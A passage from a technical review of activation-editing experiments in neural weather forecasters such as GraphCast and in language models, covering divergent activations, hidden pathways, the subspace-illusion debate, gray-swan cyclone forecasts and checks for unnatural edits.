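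| GraphCast, Gu and Last | Return convection or spin features to normal, or amplify them, within 1,500 km of the storm | Features barely active in the storm; five random directions of equal length for convection only | Resetting reduces predicted deepening by a median of 2.5 to 3.0 hPa | Dependence in seven storms; limited evidence that these features are special |
| Aurora air pollution, Hu and colleagues | Add 5 ppb of NOx to the input | Unedited run and known chemistry | Median ozone falls by 6.1 ppb, with some negative values | Aurora links NOx to ozone but doesn't obey chemical limits |
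| Aurora air pollution, Hu and colleagues | Set each of the ten highest-scoring features to zero | Unedited run | Ozone changes by up to 0.84 ppb on average | The forecast depends on the features; no chemical meaning established |
| SONNY, Cheon | Add a heatwave direction near the output | Unedited run | Europe warms by 1.42 °C | The direction can warm the forecast; not that it is specific to heatwaves |
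| Baguan, Ren and colleagues | Apply a trained correction where chosen features are active | Random and correlational choices of feature | Pressure error falls from 93.97 to 86.54 Pa | The features mark useful places for a correction |
| Aurora, Bommer and colleagues | Shift features associated with wind speed | None described | Smaller wind errors, without figures | Little until fuller results appear |
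| MOMENT and Chronos, Wiliński and colleagues | Add the difference between two kinds of series at all tokens and layers | Unedited run | A constant series becomes a trend or wave | Activations can control the output; the location of the concept remains open |
| Chronos, Mishra | Remove single features and use the reconstruction | Original model, without the autoencoder | All 392 ablations worsen the score | Less than claimed, because reconstruction error affects every result |
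| Gemma and Qwen, Merchant and Levy | Clamp features linked to time | Unedited run, general ability tests and unsuccessful features | Less look-ahead bias on open questions | Some features can change the behaviour; the reason is less certain |

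## Edits that produce activations the network never produces itself

Doubling the excess of GraphCast's vorticity feature may give layers 9 to 16 an activation that real weather never produces. Those layers still compute a forecast from it, and any difference from the unedited forecast is an effect of the edit. But this effect helps explain how GraphCast forecasts ordinary hurricanes only if the later layers process the edited activation as they would a natural one.

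Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that the network produces on natural inputs. They studied how often edits produce divergent activations and when this matters. They point out that researchers often don't test for divergence, even though some language-model experiments multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

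### How ordinary edits leave the natural range

An edit can produce a divergent activation even when every number in it is normal. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and its natural activations fill a disk of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One storm has the activation $c + (r,\ 0)$ and another has $c + (0,\ r)$. Copying the first number from the first storm into the second gives

$$\tilde{h} = c + (r,\ r), \qquad \lVert \tilde{h} - c \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r,$$

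which is 41 per cent further from the centre than any natural activation. These two storms are the worst case. If storms were spread evenly over the disk, a swap between two random ones would land outside it about 9.5 per cent of the time.

Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape formed by the network's own activations, enough swaps produce activations outside it. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), the only exception is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, where the range of one number doesn't depend on the value of the other. Weather features do depend on one another. For example, strong low-level spin usually comes with rising air, so copying only the spin feature from a hurricane into calm weather produces strong spin without the usual rising air.

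They then measured divergence in language models for three kinds of edit:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions.
- Distributed alignment search trains a linear map and swaps some of its coordinates between inputs.
- Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with $\hat{h}$.

Grant and colleagues compared the activations produced by each of three edits with the natural activations that the edit was supposed to imitate. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match the other. For all three edits, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural activations. They don't take this as proof that the methods are invalid, since the divergence may not affect the conclusion.

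The autoencoder result applies to Mishra's ablations in Chronos, which used the reconstruction. It doesn't apply directly to MacMillan and Ouellette's edits in GraphCast, because those edits add the reconstruction error back, so any divergence comes from changing the feature.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

The simplest harmless case is a change that the next layer ignores. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a direction for which $Wv = 0$, then

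$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

The result is the same for $h + v$ as for $h$, however unusual $h + v$ is. In the toy network that forecast pressure from spin and ignored moisture, moisture is never above 1, but a researcher could set it to 50 without changing the pressure forecast.

Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to all the later layers together. A change is harmless if adding it to any natural activation leaves the final output the same. Even a change to a variable the network uses can be harmless in this sense. Suppose the later layers use only the sign of a variable, to tell clockwise from anticlockwise spin, and the variable is usually near 1 in weak storms and near 5 in strong ones. Copying a 1 into the activation for a strong storm creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the forecast stays the same.

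Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. If the toy network also forecast rainfall from moisture, setting moisture to 50 would undermine a test of a claim about rain, even though it would be harmless for a claim about pressure. A change that doesn't affect the final output can also alter activations in the layers in between, which matters if a researcher wants to know what those layers do.

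Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural activations but affects the output after an edit. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four input numbers and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

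ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network adds the three units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. There are two natural activations in class A and two in class B:

| Activation | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
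| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit adds a mean difference to each class B activation. The average of A1 and A2 is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 0)$ and the average of B1 and B2 is $(0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0.5)$, so the difference is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$.

Both activations change to class A, but for different reasons. B1 changes only because of $u_3$, which is zero for all four natural activations, so the network never uses it to recognise class A. B2 changes because of $u_1$, which A1 also activates, although the edited B2 is still not a natural activation. A researcher who looked only at the scores would miss this and conclude that the direction carries the difference between the classes.

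Gu and Last tried such an edit in GraphCast by adding the average difference between activations from ERA5 and from the model's own predictions. Even if the edit had reliably improved the forecast storms, that alone wouldn't have shown that the missing difference caused the original error.

### Changes that appear only in another context

A hidden pathway can also be active without any visible sign in the test a researcher happens to run. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a context value $v$ and a third class, C, to their network. The class with the highest output wins, and ties go to A:

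$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v - 1.$$

For B1 after the edit, $u_3 = 0.5$, so $y_A$ and $y_B$ are both 0.25 and $y_C$ is $v - 0.5$. The network chooses A when $v$ is below 0.75, and the edit seems to work. When $v$ is above 0.75, it chooses C.

On natural activations $u_3$ is zero, so $y_C$ is $v - 1$, and C can't have the highest score until $v$ passes 1.25. When $v$ is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited activation therefore gives a class that no natural activation would give. If all the test cases had $v$ near zero, the researcher would never see this difference. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

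In GraphCast, the context includes sunlight, the time of year, the land–sea map and the weather at neighbouring nodes. An edit could deepen storms sensibly over the tropical Atlantic in August but have a different effect over land or in January. Ruling this out would require testing every context, which isn't practical.

### The subspace illusion and the reply

Hidden pathways are a particular worry when researchers search for a direction that has the effect they want. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers:

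$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The input therefore affects the output only through the third. The table shows the results of copying different directions from a run with input 5 into the base run, which has input 1.

| Direction copied | Hidden numbers | Output |
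|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1,\ 1,\ 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $(1,\ -1,\ 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Copying along $(1,\ 1,\ 0)/\sqrt{2}$ produces the same output as copying the third number, because the two inputs differ in the first number and the edit transfers part of that difference to the second number, which affects the output. The parasite features of Sutter, Yao and colleagues combine directions in a similar way.

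Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the language model GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the correct name is "Mary". They trained a direction in the hidden units of one MLP layer to control which name the model prefers. Copying activations along this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent, though it should have changed little if the model normally used the direction. Copying the entire hidden layer increased the preference for the correct name by 8 per cent.

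Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Editing the activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7 per cent, so the model now preferred the wrong name. The effect was still 127.5 per cent after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads don't read, and copying the whole vector gave 123.6 per cent. Because the three results are similar, they recommend searching for directions in this running sum and checking them by more than their effect on the output.

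Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a legitimate direction can have a large ignored part too. In the three-number network, the third direction splits into an ignored part and a remainder:

$$(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8) + (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2).$$

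Copying along only the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The direction that plainly carries the signal would therefore count as illusory under Makelov and colleagues' test.

This counterexample depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to length one before copying, as it is in code from Makelov and colleagues. Rescaling removes the loss in this network, and the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. The output is also 5 for $(1,\ 1,\ 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both remainders point along it. So the test can't separate the two directions here, with or without rescaling. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so two remainders can point in different directions and the test may be able to separate them.

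They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The trained MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A fall of about 50 per cent in the preference can be trivial, such as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the average preference in their sentences was strong, at about 33 to 1, and that three components with an effect of this size would change the answer.

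Part of the disagreement is about what the edit is supposed to show. In the three-number network, $(3,\ 2,\ 1)$ differs from the natural activation $(5,\ 0,\ 5)$ by $(-2,\ 2,\ -4)$, which leaves the output unchanged because $2 \times 2 - 4 = 0$. This divergence is harmless if the claim is that the direction can control the output, but it undermines a claim that the network normally sends the signal through the second number, which is zero on every natural input.

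Comparing the effect of copying one part of the activation with the effect of copying all of it can reveal this kind of problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying everything. In the table, the three directions change the output by +4, +4 and −4, and copying everything changes it by 4. Two of these effects cancel in normal use, but not when a researcher copies only one of the two directions. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction, so an unusually large effect is not stronger evidence that the part carries the concept.

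Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training that rewards larger effects tends to pick out such parts. In a small language model judging movie reviews, editing along a trained direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. In their experiments, training to match the effect of a full replacement removed most of the excess.

The scaling experiments in GraphCast are less exposed to this problem because they edit the running sum at each node, and the autoencoder was never trained to affect storms. An alignment map trained to control a storm's central pressure would need the comparison with the whole activation.

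### Unnatural states in a weather forecaster

GraphCast edits can be off-distribution for several reasons, and a large scaling factor is the easiest to recognise. In the earlier example of scaling only the excess, $s = 3$ raises a strength of 8 to 20. If the feature never exceeds 15 on ERA5, the later layers never received that value in training. Gu and Last also chose $s = 3$ for the vorticity feature, using a leave-one-out test, so their most successful edits most need to be checked against the feature's range on ERA5.

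A large $s$ doesn't necessarily produce an unnatural activation, though. GraphCast makes these storms too weak, so amplifying a feature may move it back towards the value it would have in a correctly forecast storm. When Gu and Last amplified the spin features for Ida, the total strength of the hurricane feature rose but stayed below its level on ERA5 weather. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only the total strength of one feature, not the whole activation.

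Setting a feature to zero can be a larger departure from the network's natural activations than tripling it. Suppose a mesh-bound feature always has a strength between 6 and 8 at one node, and a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 - a_f)$, so the unit outputs zero in every natural forecast. When a researcher sets $a_f$ to zero, the unit outputs 5, and the forecast may get worse because of a signal that GraphCast never normally uses. Setting the feature to its average of 7 keeps the unit's output at zero. This is another reason to repeat Gu and Last's ablation of the mesh-bound feature with a separate average for each node.

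Adding a hurricane direction in calm air creates a different mismatch. Even if a researcher copied the complete layer-8 activation from a real hurricane, GraphCast's mesh edges and latest weather state would bypass the edit and still describe calm weather. A forecast without a hurricane wouldn't show that the feature can't represent one, since the later layers might be responding to this contradiction. If a hurricane did appear, a hidden pathway could have produced it.

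Repeated edits add another problem because GraphCast's altered forecast becomes its next input. In the one-variable storm with $s = 1.5$, the pressure deficit starts at 40 hPa and grows by 10 per cent at each step. Suppose the deepest storm in the training data had a deficit of 90 hPa, and the feature's strength is also measured in hPa.

| Step | Deficit in the input (hPa) | Edited feature strength |
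|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 58.6 | 87.8 |
| 6 | 64.4 | 96.6 |
| 9 | 85.7 | 128.6 |
| 10 | 94.3 | 141.5 |

The edited feature leaves its natural range at step 6, while the forecast weather still looks normal. At step 10, the weather is outside the training data too, so GraphCast would have to process a storm deeper than any it was trained on even if the researcher stopped editing then. Such an input could have contributed to the runaway Ida forecast. Checking only the first step would miss both departures.

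Little research examines how forecasters respond to unusual inputs of this kind. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025), which perturbs the starting conditions of the neural forecaster FourCastNetv2, describes the published work on hurricane tracks as limited. A comparable test for GraphCast could run the model, without further edits, on the altered weather from an edited rollout. If the forecast soon broke down, that would show that the altered weather alone is enough to cause the failure.

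### Amplified record storms

MacMillan and Ouellette suggest scaling the hurricane feature to generate unlikely storms, possibly including some stronger than any on record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason to be careful in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it is missing from the training data.

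The researchers created gray swans by removing storms from the training data of the neural forecaster FourCastNet. Their 2024 preprint describes several versions of the model, all trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. The others had no tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, either worldwide or in one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The test storms were Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

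All versions of FourCastNet were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones from any basin couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms. Overall accuracy therefore didn't show whether a version could forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. FourCastNet did better when strong storms were missing from only one basin, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned from other basins.

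Sun and colleagues tested unedited forecasts, so their result doesn't show that an amplified storm must be wrong. But an edit can make a storm stronger than any the forecaster would produce by itself. The later layers then have to compute the wind, temperature and rainfall for a storm unlike any in the training data, and the FourCastNet result gives little reason to trust their output. A storm stronger than any before it in the Atlantic would be more credible if storms in the Pacific had been as strong.

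"Unprecedented" here means unprecedented in ERA5, not in the real atmosphere. ERA5 makes intense cyclones too weak, so a central pressure that real typhoons have reached may still be outside the range of a forecaster's training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three newer probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational models' improvement over ECMWF's conventional ensemble was larger near cyclones than globally, but the intensities they forecast stayed close to those in ERA5, even after further training on another data set. A model can evidently forecast cyclones well while producing only a limited range of intensities.

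Researchers can also produce record storms without editing activations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent to find small changes to the starting weather that would turn Hurricane Fiona (2022) into a storm like Hurricane Sandy (2012). The resulting storm followed a track like Sandy's, had a warm core and reached a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar solutions for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

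This method starts close to real weather, so the first activations are more likely to be natural. But the search rewards any change that leads to the chosen storm, including one that exploits an error in the model, and the storm may still become stronger than those in the training data. Running a different forecaster or a physics-based model from the same altered weather would be a useful check, though neither could use GraphCast's feature 3243.

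Researchers could use the FourCastNet experiment to test amplification directly. They could find a cyclone feature in the version trained without strong storms, amplify it, and compare the edited forecasts with the Category 5 storms in ERA5. If the wind, pressure and structure were all right, the feature would have helped the network extrapolate. If only the central pressure was right, there would be little reason to trust record storms produced by amplification.

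### Safeguards and their limits

Small, graded doses are the cheapest safeguard, because they show how an effect begins. Applying only a fraction of the mean-difference edit to B1 and B2 gives these scores:

| Fraction of the edit | Score for B1 | Score for B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

B2 responds from the start, through a unit that class A normally uses. B1 doesn't respond until the fraction passes two-thirds, when the silent unit switches on. A response that starts suddenly is therefore a reason to look inside the network, although a natural pathway can also have a threshold. In GraphCast, testing $s$ at closely spaced values over a single step would avoid confusing such a threshold with feedback from the rollout.

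Keeping each feature within its natural range rules out the most extreme edits. A researcher could record the feature's strength in hundreds of real hurricanes and never set it above the highest value. Resampling is stricter, because the new value comes from an actual storm. Neither method ensures that the whole activation is natural. In the disk example, both numbers came from natural activations, but the combination was outside the disk. Choosing a source storm with a similar size, position and season would help, but it would leave fewer storms available.

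To deal with combinations, a researcher can project the edited activation onto a region defined by the natural ones, replacing it with the nearest point in that region. Grant and colleagues use the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the natural activations in a class. For class A in their network, this is the line segment between A1 and A2. After projection, the class change for B1 disappears, which they take as confirmation that the change depended on the divergence.

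This test is less decisive than it looks. Both edited activations project to $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 0)$, so B2 loses its class change too, even though that change came from a unit that A1 activates. That point is the only one on the segment with a score of zero. The average of two natural class A activations can therefore fall outside class A. Averaging the activations for two hurricanes could be just as misleading, particularly if they are on opposite sides of a threshold in the later layers.

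Grant and colleagues also describe a more local method. The researcher finds the natural activations nearest to the edited one, projects the edited activation onto their main directions of variation, and adds the leftover difference to other natural activations. If the output hardly changes for any of them, the divergence counts as harmless. The procedure is approximate, and it can miss a dormant change if the chosen activations don't include the right context.

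The counterfactual latent loss tries to prevent divergence while a researcher is learning which directions to swap. For each swap, it takes the average $h_{\text{CL}}$ of natural activations that have the intended combination of values, and penalises the distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\tilde{h}\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert\tilde{h}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}.$$

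The first term measures distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Grant and colleagues added this loss to the usual training for a language model with seven billion parameters. With a small weight on the loss, divergence fell and the swaps remained as accurate.

They also tested a modified version of the loss on an artificial task with ten classes. Training on the output alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 and an interchange accuracy of 99.7 per cent. Training only on the modified loss gave 0.007 and 99.9 per cent. In a harder test, they learned the directions on one group of classes and applied them to another. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence went with higher accuracy on the new group, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in that accuracy. This supports reducing divergence, but in a much simpler setting than a weather model.

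Applying the loss to GraphCast would require real storms with the intended combination of properties, such as one storm's spin with another's surroundings. By definition, no such examples exist for a record storm. The loss also can't adjust a direction taken from an autoencoder that is already trained, though a researcher could still report the distance from $h_{\text{CL}}$.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence in directions that affect later layers. For a forecaster, the report should cover every step of the rollout and use activations from ERA5 as the reference, because an unedited rollout may have drifted. They also suggest checking which ReLU units are active. This would have caught the problem with B1, since $u_3$ is zero on all natural inputs. In networks with smoother activation functions, units are rarely exactly zero, so the researcher would have to choose what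 counts as unusually active.

Varying the context is the main protection against dormant changes. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, does this for 300 features in each of four language models. Duan adds each feature's direction in contexts where the feature is highly active, in random contexts, and in contexts where it is weak or silent, then measures how consistently the output changes in the same direction and how many other features change. Statistics available before the edit, such as how crowded the dictionary is around the feature's direction, helped predict these side effects, but the most useful statistic differed between models.

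A weather version of the test could apply the same edit to hurricanes, winter storms and calm air in different seasons and ocean basins. Edits with consistent effects across these cases would be better candidates for longer rollouts. But the test will always leave out some combinations of weather.

Grant and colleagues warn that minimising divergence "does not guarantee elimination of hidden pathways". They have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful, and their own network shows why distance can't determine this. For A1, the silent unit is exactly at its threshold because $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4 = 0$, so raising $h_1$ from 1 to 1.01 switches it on.
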